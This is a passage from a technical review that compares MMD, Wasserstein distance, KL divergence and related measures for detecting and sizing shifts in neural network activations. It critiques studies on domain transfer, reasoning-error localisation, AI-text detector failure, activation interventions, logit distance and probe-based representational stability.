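MMD with a Gaussian kernel is a poor measure of the size of a difference, because it levels off once the conditions are far apart compared with the kernel width. The energy distance keeps growing, and its square has the same units as the activations, but the square is not the average distance moved. When every activation in the 4,096-dimensional example moves by 6.4, the squared energy distance is about 0.23, while $W_1$ is 6.4. $W_1$ also limits how far the average score of a linear probe can change. A researcher can therefore use MMD or the energy distance to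 test for a difference and a Wasserstein distance to describe its size, provided the sample is large enough to estimate the Wasserstein distance.

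## Studies that ran several measures on the same representations

A study that uses only one measure can't show whether another would have led to a different conclusion. A few research teams have run several measures on the same representations and checked which one best predicted something they could observe separately, such as a model's accuracy. The best predictor varies from study to study, and the results depend heavily on how each team estimated the measures.

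### Predicting transfer between domains

Adding training data from another domain can improve a model or make it worse. A classifier for photographs, for example, might benefit from paintings but not from rough sketches. Cadet and colleagues designed RADAR to predict which extra data will help, using only the activations of an existing model. They expected two domains to combine well if the model processes them similarly.

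RADAR doesn't compare the activations directly. It takes pairs of inputs and describes how one input's activation moves from layer to layer relative to the other's. Let $h_l(x)$ be the activation of input $x$ at layer $l$, and let $x'$ be the other input. Three vectors then form a triangle:

$$a=h_l(x')-h_l(x),\qquad b=h_{l+1}(x)-h_l(x'),\qquad c=h_{l+1}(x)-h_l(x).$$

The vector $c$ is the step from $x$'s representation at one layer to its representation at the next, while $a$ followed by $b$ reaches the same end point through $h_l(x')$. RADAR records the angle between $a$ and $b$ and the relative length of the detour, $(\|a\|+\|b\|-\|c\|)/\|c\|$. Both are zero if $h_l(x')$ lies on the straight line between the ends of the step. Twelve steps between layers give 24 numbers per pair. The team collected these numbers for 32,768 pairs within the target domain and 32,768 pairs that combined the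 target with another domain. They then standardised the numbers and measured the difference between the two distributions.

One study used four measures. For KL divergence, it fitted a Gaussian mixture to each set of representations and took a weighted average of the divergences in both directions. It also calculated the sliced Wasserstein distance between the mixtures. It calculated Sinkhorn divergence and MMD directly from the samples.

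To find out how much each extra domain helped, the team trained a small classifier on the model's activations with and without that domain. Similar domains should help most, so a good distance measure should have a strongly negative rank correlation with the gain in accuracy. Each measure's score is its correlation minus that of a simple baseline, the distance between the two domains' average activations. Scores are in percentage points. Lower is better, and a positive score is worse than the baseline. The vision models (CLIP and DINOv3) processed six styles of image, and the text models processed sentiment data in eight languages.

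| Measure | CLIP | DINOv3 | Vision total | Qwen3-Embedding | EmbeddingGemma | Text total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, fitted mixtures | −9.72 | −9.87 | −19.59 | −7.13 | −30.58 | −37.71 |
| Sinkhorn | 2.81 | −4.24 | −1.43 | −13.86 | −23.50 | −37.36 |
| MMD | 62.32 | 61.45 | 123.77 | −24.04 | −9.04 | −33.08 |
| Sliced Wasserstein, fitted mixtures | 3.61 | −5.07 | −1.46 | 6.07 | −19.05 | −12.98 |

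KL divergence was clearly best on the vision models. On text, it was effectively tied with Sinkhorn divergence. Their totals differed by 0.35 points, which is smaller than the standard deviation of KL's correlations when the analysis was repeated with new random pairs (0.64 points for Qwen3-Embedding and 1.55 for EmbeddingGemma).

Qwen3-Embedding was the only model on which both MMD and Sinkhorn divergence beat KL. Converting the scores back to correlations gives about −0.25 for MMD, −0.15 for Sinkhorn and −0.08 for KL, so none of them predicted the gains well. On the vision models, MMD's correlations were positive, at about 0.19 and 0.27, which means it tended to assign larger distances to more helpful domains.

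Cadet and colleagues attribute the poor vision results of Sinkhorn divergence and MMD to noise in the individual samples. The settings could also be responsible. The paper describes the settings for the mixtures in detail, but does not give the kernel width or the strength of the Sinkhorn penalty.

### KL divergence or the fitted mixture?

The team attributes the success of KL divergence to the mixture smoothing out noise. Smoothing can't be the whole explanation, because the sliced Wasserstein distance also used fitted mixtures and did badly. But the sliced distance loses detail by averaging over projections, so its poor result doesn't show that KL is better than Wasserstein distance in general. A fairer test, which the team didn't run, would compare KL with the full Wasserstein distance between the same mixtures. It would also help to estimate KL without a mixture, for instance from nearest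 neighbours, which the team didn't do either.

They did vary the mixtures' covariance matrices, and this affected the two kinds of data differently.

| Covariance of each component | Vision total | Text total |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (no correlations) | −19.59 | −37.71 |
| Full | −11.92 | −31.55 |
| One matrix shared by all components | −14.46 | −32.15 |
| Equal variance in every direction | −16.45 | −21.99 |

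On the vision models, KL beat the other three measures whichever covariance the team chose. On text, KL would have ranked behind both Sinkhorn divergence and MMD with any covariance except diagonal. In an earlier version of the method, standardising the 24 numbers also improved the text total for KL from −33.53 to −37.46. Rescaling both sets in the same way does not change the true KL divergence, so this improvement must come from the mixture fit or from chance.

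The order of the experiments also favoured KL. Cadet and colleagues chose the features, sampling method and covariance type by comparing KL scores on these two datasets, then tested the other measures with the settings that worked best for KL. They used only the KL version on the remaining datasets. The KL version beat the simple baseline in seven of all ten combinations of model and dataset. A separate transport-based method, which also uses the data's labels, beat RADAR in three of the six vision combinations and none of the four text combinations.

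The study is good evidence that KL with fitted mixtures can outperform the alternatives on descriptors of this kind. It is less informative about whole activation vectors, because fitting a density to 32,768 points in 24 dimensions is far easier than fitting one to 1,000 points in 4,096. Ranking domains also takes less data than estimating a divergence accurately. For both vision models, the KL rankings from 256 pairs had a correlation above 0.95 with those from 65,536 pairs.

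### Finding where reasoning goes wrong

*Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* uses Wasserstein distance to improve reinforcement learning. In the standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a model writes several solutions to the same problem. Training then makes the tokens of correct solutions more likely and those of incorrect solutions less likely. Every token in a solution gets the same weight, even if the reasoning was sound until the last few lines. The proposed method, SHEAR, gives more weight to the parts of a solution where the activations differ most from those of solutions with the opposite outcome:

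1. Divide each solution into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, with a new window every 25 tokens.
2. Use Sinkhorn's algorithm to approximate $W_1$ between the last-layer activations in each window and those in every window of the opposing solutions, and keep the smallest value.
3. Divide this value by the average length of the activations.
4. Give each token the largest value among the windows that contain it, and multiply its usual weight by that value.

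Taking the smallest distance allows for problems that have several valid solutions. A window gets a high value only if it resembles no part of any opposing solution.

SHEAR raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.6% to 51.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three training runs for each method. Two other models gained 1.5 points each. The added calculations increased training time by 7% to 16%. The team reported each run's best score on the test benchmarks for both methods, so the absolute scores are somewhat inflated.

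The team then replaced Wasserstein distance with other measures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. MMD and the Chamfer distance both beat GRPO and came close to Wasserstein distance, which had the highest peak. The Chamfer distance matches each activation to its nearest neighbour in the other window and, unlike a transport plan, can use the same neighbour repeatedly. The cosine distance between the windows' average activations did worse than GRPO, levelling off at 0.4837 against 0.4884.

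The paper concludes that comparing only averages harms training. The evidence for harm is weak, because the gap of about half a percentage point is smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment also can't show that the shape of the distribution matters, since cosine distance ignores the length of the average activation as well as the shape. The Euclidean distance between the averages would have been a better control because it takes length into account.

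The team did not try KL divergence, which would have been difficult to estimate from 100 activations of 3,584 numbers each.

### Does the distance track errors?

SHEAR tested whether the Wasserstein distance follows the quality of the reasoning by cutting solutions off at many points and having the model finish each one 16 times. As solutions got longer, the average success rate fell and the average distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between the two. This figure exaggerates the relationship because both quantities change with position. Among windows at similar positions, the correlation ranged from −0.055 early in the solutions to −0.225 late. The distance therefore provides only a little information about errors beyond what the position in the text provides.

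The paper also offers a theorem to explain the signal. It assumes that a correct and an incorrect solution have the same distribution of activations at each stage until an error occurs, and different ones afterwards. If $D$ is the true Wasserstein distance between the windows after the error, the measured distance is larger on average after the error than before it, provided that

$$D>2\eta,\qquad \eta=2CMn^{-1/d}.$$

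Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a window, $d$ is the number of dimensions, $M$ is the greatest possible length of an activation, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$. The term $\eta$ is meant to cover sampling noise. But for 100 tokens in 3,584 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.9987, and 1,000 tokens would lower it only to 0.998.

The condition can't hold at these sizes. The paper assumes that the noise bound applies to any distribution of activations with lengths up to $M$. If the activations were spread evenly over a sphere of radius $M$, the nearest of 100 sampled activations would typically be about $1.4M$ from any given point. The constant $C$ must therefore be at least about 1.4, which makes $2\eta$ at least $5.5M$. But two activations with lengths up to $M$ are never more than $2M$ apart, so $D$ can't exceed $2M$.

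A bound based on a lower intrinsic dimension would be tighter. In 10 dimensions, for example, $n^{-1/d}$ would be 0.63. But the theorem would still assume that the activations in a window are independent, which is unrealistic for neighbouring tokens in one text.

The case for SHEAR therefore rests on its experiments. The average distance was about 0.67 in the first quarter of the solutions and 0.75 in the last, a small rise from a large starting value. The paper argues that the true difference exceeds the noise. Its evidence is that success rates separate correct from incorrect solutions better among windows with larger distances, with the area under the ROC curve rising from about 0.65 to above 0.97. This supports a link between distance and reasoning quality, but it doesn't measure the noise. Comparing windows from two correct solutions at the same stage would estimate the noise more directly.

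### Predicting when text detectors fail

Programs that detect AI-written text may do worse on text from a model missing from their training data. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, tested whether distances between activation distributions predict these failures. They trained five detectors to separate ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on 200 answers from each of five other models. They ran the test on two sets of questions, HC3 and ELI5.

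They ran the answers through a separate language network, DeBERTa, and kept one activation per answer. They reduced these activations to 64 principal components and fitted a Gaussian to each model's answers. They then used closed formulas to calculate the KL divergence, $W_2$ and Fréchet distance of each model's distribution from ChatGPT's. The team expected detectors to lose more accuracy on models further from ChatGPT. The table shows the rank correlations between distance and loss of accuracy, with p-values in brackets.

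| Measure | HC3 | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.298 (0.148) | −0.443 (0.027) |
| $W_2$ | −0.369 (0.070) | −0.322 (0.117) |
| Fréchet distance | −0.369 (0.070) | −0.322 (0.117) |

All the correlations were negative, the opposite of what the team expected. The detectors tended to lose more accuracy on models closer to ChatGPT. Only the correlation for KL divergence on ELI5 was significant at the 5% level; the others, including both for $W_2$, were not.

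Baidya and colleagues included the Fréchet distance to check the $W_2$ results, but their version is $W_2^2$, so the two rows had to be identical and can't serve as independent checks on each other.

This leaves four tests, and a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, which the KL result doesn't meet. The p-values also depend on the 25 combinations of detector and model being independent, but all five detectors share the same five distances. A permutation test that shuffled the five distances among the models would have only 120 arrangements. The results give no good reason to prefer KL to $W_2$, especially since $W_2$ had the stronger correlation on HC3.

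The distances themselves show more clearly that the choice of measure matters. These are the values for HC3:

| Model | KL divergence from ChatGPT (nats) | $W_2$ | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.471 | 0.682 | 0.465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.741 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.019 | 0.934 | 0.872 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.105 | 0.822 | 0.676 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.015 | 0.808 | 0.652 |

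Llama-3.1-8B is almost twice as far from ChatGPT as any other model by KL divergence, but it is in the middle by $W_2$, where TinyLlama is the furthest. The rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.5. They may disagree because Llama-3.1's activations differ from ChatGPT's in directions where ChatGPT's vary little, and KL divergence weights differences in those directions heavily.

Sample size is another concern. A Gaussian fitted to 200 activations in 64 dimensions has an expected KL divergence of about 6 nats from the true distribution, even if that distribution is Gaussian. All the reported divergences are well below this, so the team probably stabilised the covariance matrices. This would affect KL divergence more than $W_2$, because only the KL formula inverts a covariance matrix.

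The negative correlations may arise because distance from ChatGPT doesn't show whether a model's text lies closer to human writing or further from it. A short move towards human writing can make text harder to detect, even if a longer move in another direction makes no difference. It would have been useful to measure the distance from the human answers too.

The choice of network may also matter. One of the five detectors was built on DeBERTa, which also supplied the activations. On HC3, this detector's results worsened steadily as $W_2$ increased across the four models the paper lists for it, as the team had originally expected. The total change is only about 0.02, which is too small to be reliable with 200 answers per model. A further check could compare each detector's results with distances between its own activations.

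### How far the results generalise

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) measured the agreement between KL divergence and Wasserstein distance. For each task, it estimated a distribution over masks, which are lists of ones and zeros that specify which of a network's units to keep. The two measures of distance between the tasks' distributions had a correlation of 0.73, so each accounted for about half the variance in the other. The Wasserstein distance used the number of units on which two masks differ as its ground cost, while KL divergence ignores how much masks differ. The correlation may not apply to activations, which vary continuously and have unknown densities.

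The best measure can also depend on the representation, even when the data stay the same. In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) studied a model that outlines part of the heart in ultrasound images, and tried to predict how much accuracy it would lose on images from a different source. They used handcrafted image features, the internal features of a variational autoencoder, and those of the outlining model itself. The most informative measure differed between the three. The datasets that were easiest to tell apart weren't always the ones on which a model did worst. Cropping the images in a consistent way improved several of the worst results, so part of the apparent difference came from framing.

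An older comparison, in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022), favoured KL divergence. The MAUVE score, which is based on KL divergences between human and machine-written text, reflected the effect of text length, while the Fréchet distance did not. MAUVE sorts the texts into clusters and smooths the counts before comparing them, so it again applied KL divergence to a much simplified version of the data.

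RADAR, SHEAR and the detector study together do not establish a general ranking of the measures. The strongest result for KL divergence comes from RADAR, which had tens of thousands of samples and only 24 dimensions. Wasserstein distance was useful in SHEAR with 100 activations in thousands of dimensions, where a density would be very hard to fit. Chamfer distance and MMD were nearly as good there.

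RADAR compares image styles and languages, SHEAR compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and the detector study compares text from different models. None of the three directly tests whether representations stay stable across prompts. A measure that predicts transfer between languages, for example, may not be the best one for judging whether a reworded question has changed a model's activations.

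## Judging whether representations are stable

Wasserstein distance and KL divergence can lead to opposite conclusions about which of two conditions leaves a model's activations more stable. Suppose the activations at one layer have two independent Gaussian coordinates, with standard deviations of 100 and 0.1. Condition A raises the mean of the first coordinate by 10, and condition B raises the mean of the second by 0.3.

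| Condition | Change | $W_2$ from baseline | KL from baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wide coordinate rises by 10 | 10 | 0.005 |
| B | Narrow coordinate rises by 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 |

B is the stable condition when measured by Wasserstein distance, because A is 33 times as far from the baseline as B. KL divergence gives the opposite result, with B 900 times as far from the baseline as A.

### What would settle the disagreement

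$W_2$ measures how far the activations moved, which matters for tools with fixed weights. The average score of a linear probe with a weight vector of length 1 could change by up to 10 under condition A and by up to 0.3 under B. KL divergence reflects how easily each condition can be told apart from the baseline. Given one activation that is equally likely to come from the baseline or the condition, the best possible classifier would be right 52% of the time for A and 93% of the time for B. The two measures rank the conditions differently only because of the scale of the coordinates. On whitened activations, $W_2$ is 0.1 for A and 3 for B, which matches KL's ranking.

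Neither measure shows which condition has more effect on the model's answers, because that depends on how strongly later layers respond to each coordinate. If the next layer computes $ax_1+bx_2$, with positive weights, condition A changes the result by $10a$ and condition B by $0.3b$. B has the larger effect if $b$ is more than about 33 times $a$. Quemy's results for GPT-2 showed that this is possible in real models.

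A researcher can test this directly by running the model on baseline prompts, adding condition A's shift to the activations at this layer, and recording how much the next-token probabilities change, then repeating the test with condition B's shift. This tests whether each shift is enough to change the answers. It also helps to run the model under each condition and subtract that condition's shift. If the outputs return to the baseline, this suggests that the change in the answers depends on the shift. Without such evidence, the researcher should report both distances and say which kind of stability each one supports.

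### Changes to individual prompts

Neither Wasserstein distance nor KL divergence can detect a change that only swaps activations among prompts. Suppose that under a new condition, a question about France produces the activation that a question about Japan used to produce, and vice versa. Even if every prompt's representation changes in this way, the full set of activations stays the same, so both measures are zero, as is any other measure that compares only the two distributions.

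Detecting this change requires running the same prompts under both conditions and keeping track of which activation belongs to which prompt. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the activations of prompt $i$ under the two conditions. The mean squared displacement is

$$D^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-y_i\|^2.$$

The squared Wasserstein distance between the two samples can never exceed it:

$$W_2(\hat P,\hat Q)^2=\min_{\sigma}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2\le D^2.$$

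The minimum covers all one-to-one pairings, and matching each prompt with itself is one of them. The same argument works for the true distributions, because the joint distribution of a random prompt's two activations is a valid coupling. The squared distance between the means is in turn never larger than $W_2^2$, so the three quantities always have the order

$$\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|^2\le W_2^2\le D^2.$$

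For example, suppose three prompts give probe scores of 0, 4 and 10 under one condition, and 5, 1 and 11 under another. The mean rises by 1. Matching the scores in order pairs 0 with 1, 4 with 5, and 10 with 11, so $W_2$ is also 1. But the individual scores changed by 5, −3 and 1, so the mean squared change is $D^2\approx11.7$ and $D\approx3.4$. Reporting only $W_2$ would suggest that every score had risen by 1, when the first two prompts had swapped ranks.

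The average squared distance over all pairings of the two sets gives a scale for judging $D^2$. In this example the average is about 34.8, well above $D^2$, so the prompts kept much of their original arrangement. If $D^2$ were close to the average, a prompt's activation under one condition would be hardly closer to its own activation under the other condition than to those of other prompts.

Paired displacement $D$ also limits how many prompts' probe scores can change by a given amount, while $W_2$ does not. For a probe with weight vector $w$, the share of prompts whose scores change by $m$ or more is at most $\|w\|^2D^2/m^2$. If $\|w\|=1$ and $D=0.5$, scores can change by 2 or more on at most 6.25% of prompts.

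Calculating $D$ requires only a subtraction for each prompt and avoids the large noise floor that comes from matching separate samples. It still needs a baseline, because even an irrelevant edit such as an extra blank line will usually move an activation. Studies of stability should report both $D$ and $W_2$ whenever they can use the same prompts. If both are small, the individual activations and their overall distribution have changed little. If only $W_2$ is small, the individual activations have moved but their overall distribution is still similar.

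### Shifts caused by interventions

Interventions on activations are a useful test case because the researcher knows exactly what changed and can check the effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues compared altered activations with natural ones for the three methods introduced at the start.

| Intervention | Where | Altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a difference of means | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over all layers | 400 per layer (100 texts, four token positions) |
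| Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer 25 | 2,000 |
| Swapping a learned subspace | A Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters | 1,000 |

Each altered activation had a natural counterpart that the intervention was supposed to imitate. For a reconstruction, this was the original vector. For a subspace swap, it was a natural activation in which the relevant variables already had the intended values. The team measured the distance from a set of natural activations to the altered ones and, as a baseline, the distance from natural activations to the natural counterparts. This design is sensible because the altered activations and their counterparts represent the same content and the samples are the same size.

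They approximated the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn divergence from the GeomLoss package, using an exponent of 2 and a blur of 0.05. With these settings, GeomLoss uses half the squared distance as its cost, so its values are on a squared scale. The blur is tiny compared with the usual distances between activations in thousands of dimensions. The calculation is therefore close to exact matching and has the same large noise floor, which makes the natural baseline essential.

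All three methods exceeded the baseline, but the team did not report a permutation test. The size of the excess is also hard to interpret if an intervention changes the spread of the activations. The earlier Gaussian example showed that subtracting a baseline can exaggerate an increase in spread and hide a decrease. A reconstruction that loses some of the natural variation could therefore be further from the natural distribution than its excess suggests.

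The appendix adds several measures, including a score based on kernel density estimation. The team fitted a density $\hat p$ to the natural activations and calculated $-\log\hat p(v)$ for each altered activation $v$, so a higher score means a less typical activation. They present this score, like the other measures, as further evidence that the interventions shift activations, but they show the results only in a plot. They do not discuss whether the score agrees with the Wasserstein distance on the size of the shifts or the order of the three methods.

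Even full agreement would not show that KL divergence gives the same answer, because the average score is not a KL divergence. If $P$ is the natural distribution and $Q$ the altered one, and the fitted density is accurate, the average is

$$-\mathbb E_Q[\log p(v)]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+H(Q),$$

where $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the altered activations. An intervention that makes activations less varied lowers the entropy and can improve the score while the KL divergence rises. If the natural activations follow a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, for example, halving every activation lowers the average score by $0.375d$ nats. The altered activations look more typical than natural ones, yet their KL divergence from the natural distribution is about $0.318d$ nats.

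### Harmless and harmful shifts

Grant and colleagues argue that whether a shift is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Their main examples of harmless shifts lie in the behavioral null-space. For a single weight matrix $W$, a shift $v$ is in the null-space if $Wv=0$, which means $W(h+v)=Wh$ for any activation $h$. But $v$ may still change the individual terms summed in the matrix multiplication, so it could mislead a researcher studying those terms.

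The null-space of several layers together can include other kinds of shift. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, and its value normally rises with a second coordinate. Swapping the first coordinate's value between two inputs can create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change as long as the sign stays the same.

The harmful shifts, which the paper calls pernicious, activate parts of the network that are inactive for natural inputs of the intended class. The paper illustrates this with a small network whose three hidden units have nonnegative outputs. The network assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive. Class A has two natural activations, $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The third hidden unit is inactive for all four.

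Adding the difference between the class means, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, turns the class B activations into $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$ and $(0.5,0.5,1,0.5)$. The network now assigns both to class A, so the intervention seems to have worked. However, the first activation is reclassified entirely because of the third hidden unit, which never takes part in natural classifications. The second is reclassified because of the first hidden unit, which also responds to a natural member of class A. A researcher who looked only at the output would draw a false conclusion about how the network recognises class A.

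Distance does not distinguish the two cases in this example. Both altered activations are exactly $\sqrt{0.75}\approx0.87$ from each natural member of class A. The Wasserstein distance between the altered and natural sets is therefore also 0.87, and the KL divergence is infinite. Identifying which activation relies on an unnatural mechanism requires examining the hidden units.

The paper suggests moving altered activations to the nearest average of natural ones. In the example, this silences the third unit, and the network no longer assigns the activation to class A. The team takes this to confirm that the original result depended on the unnatural shift. But the check is not decisive, because the corrected activation, $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, is the mean of class A, and the network does not assign even that mean to class A.

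Some harmful shifts affect the output only in certain contexts. The team extended the network with a third class, C, and a number $v_4$ that represents the context. After the intervention, the first altered activation still gives class A when $v_4$ is 0.5, but class C once $v_4$ exceeds 0.75. Natural activations give class C only when $v_4$ exceeds 1.25. Tests in which $v_4$ stayed low would miss this difference.

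Grant and colleagues also propose a practical test for cases where only the output matters:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the altered one, and use PCA to identify the main directions in which they vary.
2. Split off the part of the altered activation that lies outside those directions.
3. Add that part to many natural activations and record the largest change in the output.
4. Treat the shift as harmless if the largest change is below a chosen tolerance.

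The same idea works for a shift caused by a system prompt. Finding one context in which the output changes proves that the shift is harmful, but no set of test prompts covers every context, so the test cannot prove that a shift is harmless.

A further experiment gives some evidence that Wasserstein distance can predict problems. The team trained small networks on artificial data with two meaningful coordinates and 16 noise coordinates, then learned which directions to swap between inputs. Using only a training objective that pulls altered activations towards natural ones lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 along the meaningful coordinates, with no loss of accuracy.

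In a harder version, the team tested each set of learned directions on classes absent from its training data. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes tended to be lower when the Wasserstein distance during training was larger, and the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy. The choice of objective may partly explain this relationship, because the runs used three objectives that affect both distance and accuracy. The team did not test KL divergence, so the experiment does not show which of the two measures predicts accuracy better.

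### Similar outputs from different representations

If a shift can leave the output unchanged, a small change in the output is weak evidence that the activations are stable. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved a strong version of this point in 2025. They considered models that calculate the probability of label or token $y$ for input $x$ as

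$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is a vector for each possible output. Most language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, their final activations must be the same up to an invertible linear transformation.

This guarantee fails when the probabilities are close but not equal. The proof starts with a model whose output vectors all have the same length $\rho$. Each final activation is closest in direction to one label's output vector, so that label is the most probable. A second model assigns the same output vectors to different labels, and the clusters of activations move with them. Both models have the same most probable label for every input, but they rank the other labels differently. As $\rho$ increases, both give nearly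 all the probability to the top label, so the KL divergence between their outputs approaches zero. The activations do not change as $\rho$ increases, and no linear transformation turns one model's activations into the other's.

In a simulation, increasing $\rho$ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other, stayed at or below 0.001.

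The team also found rearranged clusters in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The activations for trucks lay between those for cars and ships in one classifier, and between those for cars and horses in another. The two classifiers had similar test losses and a canonical correlation of 0.55. This example is weaker than the simulation because the KL divergence between the classifiers' outputs was not small, at about 1.1 nats. In other experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, so large models may be less prone to the problem than the proof alone suggests.

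The proof compares two models, but KL divergence can also miss large changes within one model because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million, and a new condition raises its logit (its score before conversion to probabilities) by 5 without changing the others. Its probability rises to about 0.00015, and the KL divergence between the outputs is only 0.00014 nats, even though the final activation had to move enough to change a logit by 5.

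A follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, avoids this problem by comparing the logits themselves. Let $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$ be the two lists of logits for input $x$, each shifted to have an average of zero. The logit distance is

$$d_{\text{logit}}=\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2}.$$

This counts a change in an improbable token's logit as much as the same change in a probable one's. The paper proves that a small logit distance does guarantee similar final activations, up to a linear transformation. The bound on the mean canonical correlation is

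$$m_{\text{CCA}}\ge1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\mu_m},$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions and $\mu_m$ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of their $m$ main directions. If that variance is very small, the guarantee is weak too.

KL divergence bounds the squared logit distance only if no token's probability falls below some minimum $\tau$. The squared distance is then at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Even for a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the bound on the squared logit distance would be more than 23,000.

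For two conditions in one model, the logit distance also limits the paired displacement. Both conditions use the same output vectors, so if $G$ is the matrix of those vectors after subtracting their average, then $u'-u=G(f'-f)$. Let $s$ be the smallest singular value of $G$, which is the least that $G$ stretches any vector of length 1. If $s$ is not zero, then at the final layer

$$W_2\le D\le\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{s}.$$

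A researcher can calculate all three from the same prompts. The bound does not apply to earlier layers, where activations may differ and then converge.

The follow-up also tested how the choice of measure affects distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The team used bird images with 33 species labels and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. They trained linear classifiers on each model's final activations to see whether the attributes could still be recovered.

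| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained with KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained with absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained with squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The student trained with KL identified species as well as the teacher did but lost almost all the information about attributes, for which guessing would give 0.03. This is clear evidence that models can perform similarly and still have very different representations. The evidence about small KL divergences is less clear, because the students trained on logits also had lower KL divergences from the teacher. Nielsen and colleagues have not tested the method on language models, where many logits for improbable tokens may be noise not worth preserving.

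### Other definitions of stability

Some studies use "stability" for properties that neither Wasserstein distance nor KL divergence measures. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) defines it as the consistency of the distances between inputs within a single set of activations. Raju randomly splits the coordinates into two halves and calculates the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half. The score, called Shesha, is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 splits. It is close to 1 if either half of the coordinates is enough to tell which inputs are similar.

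This score describes how widely a representation spreads its information across coordinates, so it depends on the choice of axes. In one demonstration, rotating the activations reduced the score from 0.903 to nearly zero, even though the distances between complete activations stayed the same. A high score also does not necessarily mean a better model. The image model DINOv2 performed well on new tasks but was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of six datasets.

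*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) uses the same name for a measure of change between two models. This version calculates the cosine distances between all pairs of prompts in each model, without the split into halves, and defines drift as 1 minus the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The study compared 23 pairs of models on 200 prompts. Most pairs were a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for a score based on centered kernel alignment (CKA). The gap was largest for Llama, with drift of 34.0% and a CKA-based score of 6.5%.

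The paper describes this as nearly twice the sensitivity of CKA, but the two percentages are on different scales, so their ratio does not show which measure detects change better. When Raju added increasing noise to 26 text-embedding models, both measures predicted the loss of accuracy almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.927 for Shesha and 0.937 for CKA. Shesha crossed a 5% alarm threshold first in 73% of the models and CKA in none, but a measure that rises faster will cross a shared threshold sooner. In a separate test that did not depend on a single threshold, the area under the ROC curve was 0.990 for Shesha and 0.987 for CKA.

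The paper attributes Shesha's advantage to its sensitivity to rotation. That explains the split-half score but not the drift score, because rotating the full activation vectors leaves the cosine distances between them unchanged. The paper also lists a sliced Wasserstein distance among its drift measures but reports no results for that distance, so it does not show how Shesha compares with optimal transport.

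The drift score and the distribution measures respond to different changes, as the next table shows for typical activations.

| Change | $W_2$ and KL | Paired displacement | Drift in cosine distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts exchange activations | Zero | Positive | Positive |
| Every activation doubles in length | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Every activation rotates in the same way | Positive | Positive | Zero |

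A low drift score means that prompts that were similar to one another still are, which is useful when comparing models whose coordinates have no shared meaning. Within one model, however, the score could stay low despite a rotation that makes an existing probe useless.

*Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation of truth as stable if a linear probe's decision boundary hardly moves when some of its training labels change. The team trained a probe on activations from 16 open models to separate true statements from all others. They then labeled as true some statements that are neither true nor false, and retrained the probe. They measured the angle between the old and new weight vectors, the change in the probe's offset, and the share of judgments that flipped.

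Statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk, moved the boundary most and flipped up to 40% of judgments. Statements from well-known fiction flipped no more than 8.2%. A later version of the study, with 21 models, found smaller effects on the probe. The median share of true statements that the probe stopped classifying as true was below 8% in all three subject areas. The corresponding share for the models' own answers was often above 50%.

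The probe experiment changed only the labels, so the Wasserstein distance and KL divergence between the activations in the original and relabelled cases would both be zero. The results show how sensitive a truth probe is to the definition of truth, but not whether a different prompt would change the model's representation of a statement. To test that, a researcher can train a probe under one condition, apply it without retraining to the same statements under another, and count how many judgments flip. The researcher should also report how much the scores change, because a tiny movement can flip the judgment of a statement near the boundary.
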